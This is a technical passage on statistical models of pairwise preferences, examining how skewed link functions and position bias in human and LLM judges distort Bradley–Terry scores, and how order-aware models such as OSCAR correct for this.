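A growing average is evidence against a constant β, but other skewed curves would also produce one. The largest gaps are also of limited use, because the better item rarely loses. At a gap of 2, it loses from the first slot about 6 times in 10,000, so most datasets would contain no such losses and the estimated log-odds would be infinite.

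The analyst can instead fit both σ(ax + β) and 1 − exp(−exp(ax + c)) to all the votes. The one with the higher maximum likelihood fits better, and the comparison needs no correction for complexity because each has two parameters besides the scores.

Distinguishing the logistic curve from the complementary log-log curve takes a lot of data because the two are so close. Suppose the complementary log-log link is correct and a third of the comparisons fall at each of the gaps −1, 0 and 1. The best-fitting logistic curve then predicts first-slot win rates of 28.7%, 67.3% and 91.4%, against true rates of 30.8%, 63.2% and 93.4%. Even an analyst who knew the relative sizes of the gaps would need about 1,500 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of rejecting the logistic curve at the 5% level. An analyst who had to estimate the gaps from the same votes would need more.

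Small datasets give almost no guidance on which link to choose. In *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions*, Tasdan (2026) fitted six links to 103 days of rainfall and wind records from Illinois. Their scores on the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, all fell within 0.1 of one another, a difference too small to justify preferring any of them.

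### Skewed links in payments, travel and shopping

The evidence that skewed links can improve a model comes mostly from other kinds of decision. Wang and Dey (2010), in *Generalized Extreme Value Regression for Binary Response Data*, built a family of links from the generalized extreme value distribution, which adds a shape parameter ξ to the Gumbel:

F(x) = 1 − exp(−(1 − ξx)^(−1/ξ)).

As ξ approaches zero, this becomes the complementary log-log link. Other values of ξ change the skew, but every link in the family gives a probability of 63.2% at x = 0.

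Wang and Dey applied the links to 15,175 payments from firms to an equipment vendor, 71% of them made by traditional methods such as checks. On the deviance information criterion, where lower is better, the logistic link scored 16,759, the complementary log-log link 16,661 and the generalized link 16,447. The generalized link also predicted a held-out tenth of the payments best. Its estimated ξ was 1.40, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

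They then swapped the labels of the two payment methods. The logistic link's score barely changed, but the complementary log-log link's score worsened to 16,815, so a link skewed in the wrong direction fitted worse than one with no skew. In pairwise data, swapping the labels corresponds to changing the reference slot, so an analyst should try both 1 − exp(−exp(x)) and its mirror image. The link's name does not reliably indicate its direction, because Tasdan uses "complementary log-log" for 1 − exp(−exp(x)), while a formula under that name in Wang and Dey's text describes the mirror image.

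A large ξ would also cause problems with human or AI raters. When ξ is positive, the curve reaches exactly 1 at x = 1/ξ, which is a gap of only 0.71 for the payments estimate. The model would then assign zero probability to even one careless vote against a first item with a larger lead.

Brathwaite and Walker (2016), in *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice*, developed four skewed models and applied them to travel choices, where most predicted better than the standard logit model. They wanted to model data in which one option is rare, such as cycling to work in the United States, though they caution that a symmetric curve can also produce rare choices. Rarity is a weaker reason to use skewed models for pairwise comparisons, because raters shown options in random order pick the first slot about half the time unless the order effect is strong.

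Asymmetry also has a different meaning in their work. They call a model asymmetric if raising an option's index, its predicted attractiveness, from the 50% point changes its probability by a different amount than lowering it equally. Several earlier models that they review keep the logit formula but transform each option's index V with an increasing function S. For two options,

P(i beats j) = σ(S(V_i) − S(V_j)).

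If S is the same for every option, this is the Bradley–Terry model with scores S(V), and swapping the order of the options does not change the choice probabilities. Evidence for this kind of asymmetry is therefore not evidence of an order effect.

Skew can also differ from one option to another. *A Multinomial Probit Model for Asymmetric Choice Responses* (Looi, Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering, 2026) replaces the normal noise in a standard choice model with skew-normal noise and gives each option its own skewness parameter. In 2,657 laundry detergent purchases, the model showed clear skew for the brand EraPlus, measured relative to Wisk. In 4,956 ketchup purchases, the clearest skew was for Del Monte relative to Heinz.

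The new model improved prediction only slightly. Averaged over 300 random splits of the data, the share of unseen detergent purchases it predicted correctly rose from 49.58% to 49.67%, and for ketchup it rose from 58.02% to 58.04%. Such small gains do not rule out skewed noise. In a simulation with strongly skewed noise, the new model raised the share of correct predictions by only 0.2 percentage points, but it recovered choice probabilities that the symmetric model got wrong.

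These shopping results support the idea that noise differs by item. They don't show that a rater's noise depends on the slot, and the model does not identify why a brand's noise is skewed.

### Why a skewed link fails on "chosen minus rejected"

Developers often store each training comparison as a chosen response and a rejected one. Let m be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(m). A developer who suspects skewed errors might replace σ with the complementary log-log curve and minimise −log(1 − exp(−exp(m))).

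The replacement is not a valid probability model because it drops the reference slot that a skewed curve requires. The probabilities of the two possible outcomes add up to 1.264 when the responses are equally good and 1.242 when their scores differ by 1. With the mirror-image curve, they add up to only 0.736 when the responses are equally good.

A valid likelihood needs the slot of the chosen response:

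- chosen response was first: 1 − exp(−exp(m))
- chosen response was second: exp(−exp(−m)).

The developer can't tell which formula applies if the dataset has lost the order.

The invalid formula may still work as a loss function, a quantity that training reduces without treating it as a probability. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) shows how to interpret the scores in that case. If φ(m) is a differentiable loss, the only link that consistently turns a score gap v into a probability is

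φ′(−v) / (φ′(−v) + φ′(v)),

where φ′ is the slope of the loss. Replacing v with −v turns this probability into one minus itself, so the implied link is always symmetric.

With the complementary log-log loss, a gap of 1 corresponds to an 81% chance of winning, whereas the original curve would give 93%. Evenly split votes give a gap of zero, and higher win rates give larger gaps. The loss can therefore rank two responses correctly when the votes reflect quality, but it cannot represent an order effect.

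Many alignment methods already use losses that do not come from a likelihood. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of convex losses for training a language model directly on comparisons. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) lists the losses of three methods in this family: −log σ(m) for DPO, (1 − m)² for IPO and max(0, 1 − m) for SLiC. Applying the formula above to the IPO loss gives a straight-line link, with probability (1 + v)/2 for gaps between −1 and 1. The SLiC loss is a hinge loss, which *Composite Binary Losses* finds suitable for predicting the winner but not for estimating the probability of winning.

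Amini and colleagues' method subtracts an offset Δ from the gap m, so its loss is −log σ(m − Δ). With a fixed offset of 0.5 and two equally good responses, each outcome has a probability of 37.8%, for a total of 75.5%. The remaining 24.5% is the chance that the two perceived qualities lie within 0.5 of each other.

The loss nevertheless trained models well. In one experiment, the researchers steered a small language model towards positive film reviews while trying to keep it close to the original model. The offset method produced all of the best trade-offs between these goals at two of three dataset sizes, and 66% of them at the third. However, the offset cannot stand in for β, because it always counts against the chosen response, regardless of its slot.

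### Little direct evidence from pairwise preferences

No published study appears to fit a complementary log-log or other Gumbel-type link to pairwise preferences from people or LLM judges. The case for using such links here is therefore theoretical, with indirect support from data on purchases and payments.

Some frameworks exclude asymmetric links by definition. For example, *When Less Is More* (2025) requires links for comparisons to be symmetric.

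Makur and Singh tested the logistic and normal links on votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, the forerunner of Arena, and kept track of which response came first. They repeatedly split the votes at random, using one half to estimate the scores and the other to check the fit. The fit was poor enough to cross their threshold in about 10% of the splits with small groups of chatbots and about 60% with 21 chatbots.

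This is evidence against the simplest symmetric models for large groups, but it doesn't favour a Gumbel-type link. An ordinary order effect or circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) could cause the poor fit. Makur and Singh did not fit a skewed link or a logistic link with β, either of which would have helped to separate these explanations.

Researchers could test for skew with data like Cai and colleagues' 410,000 LLM judgments, which include every comparison in both orders. Until someone does, the logistic link with β is the better default, though a growing average in the both-orders check is a reason to try a skewed link.

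## When one item is shown first more often than the other

When an analyst fits the Bradley–Terry model without the order term β, the order effect biases the scores. An item that often appears in the favoured slot then gets a score that is too high.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by x and appears first in a fraction q of their comparisons. A wins with probability σ(x + β) when it is first and σ(x − β) when it is second, so its expected win rate is

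qσ(x + β) + (1 − q)σ(x − β).

The symmetric model treats the log-odds of this pooled win rate as the quality gap.

Suppose the two answers are equally good, β is 1, and A appears first in 800 of 1,000 comparisons. A should win about 585 of those 800 and 54 of the other 200, for a total of 639. The log-odds of a 63.9% win rate are 0.57, so the model's estimate has A ahead by 0.57 when the true gap is zero.

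If A is actually worse by 0.3, it still wins 57.7% of the comparisons and appears better by 0.31. A would have to be worse by about 0.66 before the model ranked the two answers correctly.

For equally good answers, the win rate simplifies to (1 + (2q − 1)D)/2, where D is the net first-slot preference. The false gap is close to (2q − 1)β when β is small. The exact values are:

| Order effect β | A first in 50% | A first in 60% | A first in 80% | A first in 100% |
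|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

### How the error spreads across many items

With more than two items, each score has to fit an item's results against all its opponents, so an imbalance in one pair can move other scores too. Liu and colleagues prove a formula for the shift when the omitted effects are small:

shift in the fitted parameters ≈ H⁻¹Bε.

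Here ε lists the omitted effects, and H and B are weighted averages over the comparisons. With a single judge of sensitivity 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted regression. The score shifts δ are the values that minimise

Σ w (β − (δ_first − δ_second))²,

where the sum runs over comparisons. The weight w is p(1 − p), and p is the probability that the first item would win if there were no order effect.

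The formula describes a regression of the omitted order effect on the differences between scores. Any part of the order effect that those differences can reproduce appears as a difference in quality. Close contests get the most weight because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2. The formula omits an error that grows with the square of β.

The table applies the regression to five designs. The first two results are exact for any qualities and any β. The third and fourth assume that the items are equally good and that every pair is compared equally often.

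| Design | False lead in the symmetric fit |
|---|---|
| Baseline always second, rivals always first | β for every rival over the baseline, none between rivals |
| New models always first, old models always second | β for every new model over every old one, none within either group |
| Ten numbered items, lower number first in 75% of comparisons | 0.9β for item 1 over item 10, but 0.1β for item 1 over item 2 |
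| Long answer first in 85% of long–short pairs, other pairs balanced | 0.7β for every long answer over every short one, none within either group |
| Every pair balanced | None at first order |

The third design shows how other comparisons can reduce the error. The votes between items 1 and 2 alone would give a gap of 0.5β. But both items usually appear first against the other eight and get similar results, which brings their scores closer together.

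Liu and colleagues point out that the order has to be balanced within each pair, and that equal totals are not enough. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is worse than both by 3, and β is 1. A always appears before B, B before C, and C before A, and the three pairs are compared equally often. Each item is first in half of its comparisons, yet the symmetric fit puts A above B by 0.66. A is first against B, an equal opponent, where order changes many results, and second against C, a much weaker one, where order changes few. B is second against A and first against C, so it loses more from the order than it gains.

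Each judge also has to see A first as often as second. If one judge favours the first slot and always sees A first, and another favours the second slot and always sees A second, A gets the favoured slot with both judges, even though it appears equally often in each slot overall.

If each judge sees each pair equally often in both orders, position bias cancels to first order, whichever slot the judge prefers. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far, at least for position bias, when they argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that randomising the order cannot remove judges' biases, because the biases differ in direction.

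Showing one item first more often than the other distorts fitted sensitivities as well as scores. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 1 and a β of 1, who compares responses whose quality gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the better response appears first in 40% of comparisons, the symmetric fit gives a sensitivity of 0.53. The estimate rises to about 0.8 with an even split, and to about 1.1 when the better response appears first in 60% of comparisons.

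### A fixed baseline

Evaluators often compare many systems with one baseline. If the baseline is always shown second, the log-odds that system i beats it are s_i − s_baseline + β. The symmetric model fits these results perfectly by adding β to every system's lead over the baseline. The systems are still ranked correctly against each other, but a system that appears to beat the baseline may be worse than it.

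Differences in win rate do change, even between the systems. If one system is equal to the baseline and another is better by 0.5, they should win 50% and 62% of the time. With a β of 1, they win 73% and 82%, so the difference shrinks from 12 percentage points to 9.

This argument holds only if β is the same for every system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) tested 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, using four LLM judges and both orders. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it appeared first. This advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one system.

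Some of that spread is probably chance, since each system had at most 96 prompt-judge combinations in each order. Some also comes from the logistic curve, because the same β changes a 50% win rate more than a 10% one. Still, the results give little reason to assume that the bias cancels exactly between systems.

Anand compares the 8.6 points with 53 win-rate improvements reported in published papers, which had a median of 7.0 points. This comparison applies to the worst case, where one system always appears before the baseline and its competitor always appears after it. A system that always appears first gains about half as much, 4.3 points, over its result in a balanced test. Much of the bias cancels if both systems always appear in the same slot.

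### Why more votes do not help

Collecting more votes reduces random error but does not change the expected win rate. In the example where A is worse by 0.3, the estimate approaches 0.31 as the analyst collects more votes, as long as A still appears first 80% of the time.

As votes accumulate, the confidence interval narrows around 0.31. If each comparison independently has an 80% chance of showing A first, the usual 95% interval contains the true gap of −0.3 about 67% of the time with 25 votes, about 14% of the time with 100, and almost never with 400.

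Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with eight candidate models and five judges. All five judges saw the same two responses to each prompt in the same order, and the longer response came first in 85% of prompts. Three judges favoured the response shown first, and two favoured the one shown second. The judges also favoured longer responses, and each had a bias for or against models from its own family.

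The researchers generated 100 datasets at each of four sizes and calculated 95% intervals for the candidates' chances of beating one another. Intervals from a model with no bias terms contained the true values 55.3% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36.3% with 10,000. Coverage stayed between 94.4% and 95.2% when the model included position, length and family effects.

The simpler model omitted length and family as well as position, so position was not the only cause of this failure. With 10,000 judgments, the model's typical error in the win probabilities was 0.116. Adding only a length term reduced the error to 0.053, a larger reduction than either of the other terms gave alone, and the full model reduced it to 0.024. Liu and colleagues say the length term helped because length was linked to display order.

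Further runs with 2,500 judgments ruled out correlation between judgments of the same prompt as the reason the intervals failed. The simpler model's coverage was 95.6% when only the three biases were removed and 38.1% when only the correlation was removed.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves a parallel result for length bias. If the analyst leaves this bias out of the statistical model, each answer's score converges to its quality plus a bonus for its length, and collecting more comparisons does not remove the bonus. In the paper's test with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the uncorrected statistical model found on average only half of the five best answers among 30, and more comparisons did not improve this.

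### Simulated and real tests of lopsided order

Cai and colleagues simulated four judges comparing ten items. In each pair, one designated item appeared first 75% of the time. Most of the judges' order effects were between 0.3 and 1.2 in size, usually favouring the item shown first. The researchers combined the judges' votes with a smaller number of human votes to estimate human preferences.

Methods that ignored order did worse under this display, at both ranking the items and predicting human choices. With 20,000 LLM judgments, the methods that modelled order estimated the order effects with a typical error of 0.039. The methods that ignored order set every order effect to zero, so their error of 0.68 reflects only the size of the true effects.

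The order-aware methods also assumed a single order effect per judge. Cai and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the true effect vary from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1. The methods lost some accuracy but still beat the version that ignored order.

Cai and colleagues then took real judgments from five order-sensitive LLM judges that had evaluated every comparison in both orders. They kept all the judgments in one order and discarded 95% of those in the other. A pooled model that ignored both the order and which judge made each judgment became markedly worse at predicting held-out human votes. The order-aware models remained stable on all three datasets.

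### Reordering alone can change the winner

In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with ChatGPT on 80 questions. They gave the judge a prompt with a slot for each assistant's response and told it not to let the order affect its decision.

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2 of the 80 questions when its answers came first and 66 when they came second. The responses were the same in both orders. By the pooled win-rate formula, Vicuna would win a majority of the comparisons if it appeared second in 60% of them.

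GPT-4 instead favoured the answer shown first, and order affected it less. Vicuna won 41 questions when its answer came first and 19 when it came second, so it would need to come first more than 95% of the time to win a majority.

The effect of order also depended on the quality gap between the chatbots. When Vicuna was compared with Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 74 wins in either order. ChatGPT gave Vicuna 72 wins when Vicuna came second but only 30 when it came first, so the stronger chatbot could lose its majority when shown in an unfavourable position.

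Newer judges still have this problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave each of four judges 1,200 pairs in both orders and required them to choose a winner. The share of pairs in which a judge picked the same slot both times, so that the winner depended on the order, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### How the imbalance arises

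The simplest cause of this imbalance is a fixed template, as when a developer always puts the new chatbot's answer in slot A. Public datasets can have this problem too. Cai and colleagues report that the original display order is one-sided in PandaLM, a benchmark of human preferences between model responses.

Many evaluators don't report any precaution against order effects. Anand audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that compared systems using an LLM judge, and found that only 15.9% controlled the presentation order. The rate among pairwise evaluations may be higher, because the audit also included papers in which the judge scored one response at a time.

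Scheduling can also put some models in one slot more often than the other. Katoch and colleagues found that in data from MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chatbots, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b had the opposite pattern. They estimated β at −0.165, a slight preference for the second slot that would have helped claude-v1.

Liu and colleagues analysed MT-Bench judgments from 20 LLM judges. Their model ranked claude-v1 first without a position term, but adding the term put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes. The change could have occurred because some items were shown first more often than others. However, the two papers used different sets of judgments, and Liu and colleagues did not separate the effect of this imbalance from other effects of omitting position.

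Katoch and colleagues also compared rankings before and after correcting for several biases together. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they disagreed on about one pair of models in ten. Position accounts for an unknown share of that disagreement.

Chance also produces imbalances, but these are less serious. If an evaluator randomises the order of ten comparisons, a split of 7 to 3 or worse occurs about a third of the time. Such splits even out as votes accumulate, and the usual interval for a single pair already allows for them. An imbalance caused by a template or a schedule persists however many votes the evaluator collects.

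Order can also depend on a property of the answers, such as their length or source. An interface might put short answers first so that both fit on the screen, or a dataset might always list the human-written answer before the model's. In the symmetric fit, the order effect then appears as an effect of that property. If short answers usually come first and the judge favours the first slot, the judge will seem to prefer short answers. If the same judge prefers long answers, the two biases can cancel, so that neither appears in the scores.

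## What balanced order does not remove: shrunken quality gaps

Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes the false lead, but the pooled votes still understate the quality gap between the items. In an earlier example, A won 80 of 100 comparisons when it appeared first and 60 of 100 when it appeared second. Averaging the log-odds of these two win rates gave a quality gap of 0.90. Pooling the votes gives A 140 wins out of 200, or 70%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.85.

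The loss is small here because the order effect is moderate. A strong order effect can remove most of the gap, and a judge that responds to quality may then seem unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

### The order-averaged curve

Take a rater with sensitivity a and order effect β, and let x be the score of item i minus the score of item j. The rater picks i with probability σ(ax + β) when i is first and σ(ax − β) when i is second. If half the comparisons use each order, the expected win rate of i is

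m(x) = [σ(ax + β) + σ(ax − β)] / 2.

At x = 0 the two terms are σ(β) and σ(−β), which add up to 1. Their average, m(0), is therefore 1/2, so equally good items split the votes evenly. The averaged curve also satisfies the symmetry condition, m(x) + m(−x) = 1, even though the rater favours one slot.

The slope of the curve shows what averaging does to sensitivity:

1. The logistic curve has slope p(1 − p) where its height is p. At x = 0 the two terms have heights σ(β) and 1 − σ(β), so each has slope aσ(β)[1 − σ(β)], and so does their average.
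2. Dividing by m(1 − m), which is 1/4 at x = 0, converts this to a slope in log-odds: 4aσ(β)[1 − σ(β)].
3. Because D = 2σ(β) − 1, the two heights are (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2. The log-odds slope is therefore a(1 − D²).

Liu and colleagues derive this factor. Their judge with D = 0.8 picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, and near equal quality it appears to have only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its true sensitivity. The logistic curve is flatter at 90% and 10% than at 50%. Position already determines most of the judge's votes, so a slightly better response changes few of them in either order.

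| Order effect β | First item's share when items are equal | D | Sensitivity that remains, 1 − D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.15 | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 42% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 7% |

When the order effect β is small, the fraction of sensitivity lost is about β²/4, which is why a first-order formula shows no error for balanced pairs. An order effect as large as the home advantage in the baseball data would reduce sensitivity by only about 2%.

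The loss is greatest between equally good items. At any gap, the slope is a(1 − V), where V is the share of vote variance that comes from display order. V equals D² at x = 0 and falls towards zero as the gap grows, because a much better item wins in either slot. The next table shows the result for a rater with a = 1 and D = 0.8.

| True gap x | Win rate without an order effect | Order-averaged win rate | Log-odds of the averaged rate |
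|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 73% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 88% | 72% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 2.56 |

An analyst normally fits one sensitivity to comparisons with many gaps. Liu and colleagues prove that, with balanced order and known gaps, omitting β always gives a fitted sensitivity above zero but below the true value. The fitted value approaches a(1 − D²) as the gaps shrink. In their calculation with gaps spread evenly from −1 to 1, a rater with a true sensitivity of 1 and a β of 4 gets a fitted sensitivity of 0.08, close to the 0.07 in the first table.

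If one judge supplies all the votes, the shrinkage appears entirely in the scores, because the analyst has fixed that judge's sensitivity, a, at 1. With several judges, the shrinkage also changes their fitted sensitivities relative to one another.

### The same factor for other link functions

Liu and colleagues prove the result for the logistic curve. A short calculation, not in their paper, extends it to any curve F that gives the probability of picking the first item and has a nonzero slope at x = 0.

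Item i wins with probability F(x) from the first slot and 1 − F(−x) from the second, so

m(x) = [F(x) + 1 − F(−x)] / 2.

Again m(0) = 1/2. The slope of m at zero is F′(0), which makes its log-odds slope 4F′(0). The log-odds slope of the original curve is F′(0)/[F(0)(1 − F(0))]. Dividing the first by the second gives

4F(0)(1 − F(0)) = 1 − D²,

since D = 2F(0) − 1. The shape of the curve has dropped out, and only the rater's preference between equally good items matters.

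For the complementary log-log link, F(0) is 0.632 and the shrinkage factor is 0.93. If a skewed link splits the votes evenly between equal items, the factor is 1, so averaging removes the skew without reducing the slope at a quality gap of zero. For every link, the factor applies only near that gap, and the loss at larger gaps depends on the shape of F.

### Why one set of scores cannot fit the averaged votes

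Averaging shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits. It would still fit, with a smaller scale, if averaging shrank every gap by the same factor. Suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and the rater has a D of 0.8. The averaged log-odds are 0.39 for A over B, 0.39 for B over C and 0.93 for A over C. Under Bradley–Terry, the last number would have to be 0.78, the sum of the first two.

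Cai and colleagues prove that this failure is general. If β is not zero and the comparisons include three items that are all compared with one another, no single set of scores reproduces the averaged win rates, except in special cases, such as when two items are exactly equal.

The misfit can still be too small to matter. With a β of 0.5, the same three items give log-odds of 0.94, 0.94 and 1.91, and the first two add up to 1.89, only 0.02 less than the third. Cai and colleagues also use an approximation to show that order averaging acts almost like a change of scale when β or the gaps are small.

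### An odds ratio that changes without confounding

Statisticians call the underlying problem non-collapsibility. In a logistic regression, leaving out a variable that helps predict the outcome changes the other coefficients, even when that variable is unrelated to the other predictors.

*Making apples from oranges* illustrates this with a randomised medical treatment that multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10. Patients also differ in a background variable that adds anything from −10 to 10 to their log-odds. Averaging over that variable gives an outcome rate of 50% without treatment and about 62% with it, an odds ratio of only 1.6. The ratio is this small, even though randomisation prevented confounding, because most patients' outcomes were nearly certain with or without treatment.

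Display order plays the role of the background variable, and the quality gap plays the role of the treatment. Balancing the order prevents confounding between them but does not remove the non-collapsibility, which comes from measuring effects in odds. A ratio of probabilities is collapsible, as Pearce (2026) notes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*.

If a website shows answers in random order, the averaged win rate m(x) is an answer's expected share of the votes there. But analysts will draw wrong conclusions if they treat its log-odds as the rater's response to quality, or use it to compare raters with different order effects.

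### When the ranking survives

For a single rater with one order effect, m(x) increases with x and equals 1/2 at x = 0, so the better item in every pair is expected to win most of the votes. If every pair also appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows total wins. That ranking is correct given enough votes, because a better item has a higher expected win rate against every opponent than a worse item does.

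The ranking can be wrong when some pairs are never compared. Suppose a rater with D = 0.8 sees every pair in balanced order but compares A only with C, and A is better by 2. The rater also compares B with E and E with C. B is better than E by 1.1, and E is better than C by 1.1, so B is 2.2 better than C and should rank above A. But A's fitted lead over C is 0.93, while B's is 0.87 (two gaps of about 0.44 each), so A ranks first. This happens because the two small gaps between B and C shrink proportionally more than the one large gap between A and C.

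Order effects can also change the outcome when judges disagree. Suppose one judge prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 0.6. With no order effects, A wins 73% of the first judge's votes and 35% of the second's, an average of 54%. If the first judge has a D of 0.8, A wins only 60% of that judge's votes, the average falls to 48%, and B wins. Position bias has reduced the first judge's influence on the result, although its opinion of the answers is the same.

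Balanced order does not guarantee an even split between two equally good items if one gains more than the other from appearing first. If appearing first adds 1 to A's log-odds of winning and nothing to B's, A wins 62% of the comparisons between them.

### The OSCAR model

Liu and colleagues' model, OSCAR, estimates order effects and sensitivities together. For judge k, the log-odds that the response in slot A wins are

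a_k(s_A − s_B) + β_k + c_k L + f_k F.

L is the logarithm of the ratio of the two responses' lengths, in standard deviations. F is 1 if only the response in slot A comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the response in slot B does, and 0 otherwise. Each judge has its own a, β, c and f, but the candidates' scores are the same for all judges. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

After fitting the model, the researchers set the three bias terms to zero and calculate how often a judge of average sensitivity would prefer one candidate to another. Their confidence intervals allow for judgments about the same prompt being similar. In their main simulation, intervals calculated as if the judgments were independent contained the true value 83–84% of the time instead of 95%.

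The data cannot always determine the family term. Suppose families A and B each supply one candidate and one judge, and each judge's votes split evenly between the candidates. The candidates may be equal and the judges unbiased. But the votes would be the same if candidate A were better by 1, judge A were biased against its own family by 1, and judge B were biased towards its own family by 1. A judge from a third family can distinguish these explanations because it has no family bias between the two candidates.

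### Testing the factor on LLM judges

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 65,208 judgments collected for *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026). In the largest of the four datasets, In-House, 18 judges compare 45 language models on 990 questions. The others use material from UltraFeedback, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues had told the judges to avoid position bias, but one judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, still chose the first response more than 99% of the time when shown the same two In-House responses in both orders.

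The main test of the 1 − D² factor used separate groups of In-House questions:

1. On 594 questions, the researchers estimated each judge's order effect from pairs that it had seen in both orders, and then estimated the candidates' scores.
2. On another 198 questions, they kept the scores fixed and estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, once without an order effect and once with the order effect from the first step.
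3. They compared the ratio of the two sensitivities with 1 − D².

Of the 15 judges with usable ratios, 14 had higher sensitivity when the fit included the order effect. The correlation between observed and predicted ratios was 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. On average, the observed ratio was 1.03 times the prediction (95% interval 0.98 to 1.08).

The two judges with the strongest order effects among the 15 changed most:

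| Judge | D | Sensitivity without order effect | Sensitivity with order effect | Observed ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.71 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The correlation depends heavily on these two judges. Eleven of the others have predicted ratios between 0.87 and 1, which leaves little variation to explain.

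Much of the agreement also follows from arithmetic. Let S be the sum of each quality gap times its vote (1 if the first response won, 0 if it lost), and let Q be the sum of the squared gaps. When the gaps are small and the orders balanced, the fitted sensitivity is about 4S/Q without the order effect and 4S/[Q(1 − D²)] with it. The first divided by the second is 1 − D², whatever the votes were. The test therefore confirms that the approximation works at the gaps and display orders found in real data. It does not show that order adds a constant to a judge's log-odds, or that the higher sensitivity is the true one.

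Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivities of real judges are unknown. In their simulations, where the true values are known, the typical error in the estimated sensitivities with 10,000 judgments was 0.19 when the model omitted an order effect and 0.05 when it included one. The display order in those simulations was unbalanced, so undoing the shrinkage accounts for only part of the improvement.

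The researchers left GLM-4.5-Air, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Mixtral-8x7B out of the comparison. These judges had the strongest order effects, with D between 0.90 and 0.94. GLM-4.5-Air had a sensitivity of zero without the order effect and 0.11 with it. The other two had small positive sensitivities without it and zero with it, so their ratios were undefined. The test therefore doesn't cover the judges for which the predicted shrinkage is largest. It also doesn't show that two of them could tell better answers from worse ones at all, although 198 questions is a small sample for judges whose votes depend so little on the answers.

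Averaging the two orders before fitting did not restore the lost sensitivity. Among the same 15 judges, the median sensitivity after averaging was 93% of the value from a model that includes order effects. The figure was 71% for gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Llama-4-Scout.

### Predictions and rankings with a position term

Liu and colleagues also used log loss to measure how well each model predicted judgments on new prompts. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693.

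| Dataset | Sensitivities only | Sensitivities and order effects | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.482 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 14% |

Adding length and family terms to the order effects lowered log loss by at most 0.007. On In-House, giving every judge the same sensitivity in the full model raised log loss by only 0.006, while adding order effects lowered it by 0.141. Knowing these judges' slot preferences therefore helps predict their votes far more than knowing their sensitivities.

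Measuring quality is a different task from predicting which slot a judge will pick. To test it, the researchers used the MT-Bench judges' scores to predict 1,689 human votes on the same responses. Including order effects reduced the log loss from 0.569 to 0.560, or about 1.5%. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, but the gain is much smaller than in the table.

The change in first place reported earlier, from claude-v1 to GPT-4, comes from a ranking based on the same human votes. Adding order effects swapped only the top two models, and the other four kept their places.

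### Position bias mistaken for poor judgment

Xu and colleagues' method gives more influence to judges with higher fitted sensitivity. The weighting happens inside the likelihood. For each item, the fitted scores make the following sum zero over all its comparisons:

Σ a_k × (actual result − expected result).

A vote from a judge with a sensitivity of 2 moves the scores twice as far as an equally surprising vote from a judge with a sensitivity of 1. The model has no term for order effects, so each judge's weight reflects both its response to quality and its preference for a slot.

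Xu and colleagues published sensitivities for eight In-House judges. Liu and colleagues set them beside the difference between each judge's win rates for slots A and B:

| Judge | Published sensitivity | Difference between slots |
|---|---|---|
| kimi-k2-thinking-turbo | 3.51 | 8 points |
| moonshot-v1-128k | 2.91 | 12 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.84 | 13 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.87 | 63 points |
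| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.42 | 33 points |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.63 | 64 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.45 | 95 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.05 | 98 points |

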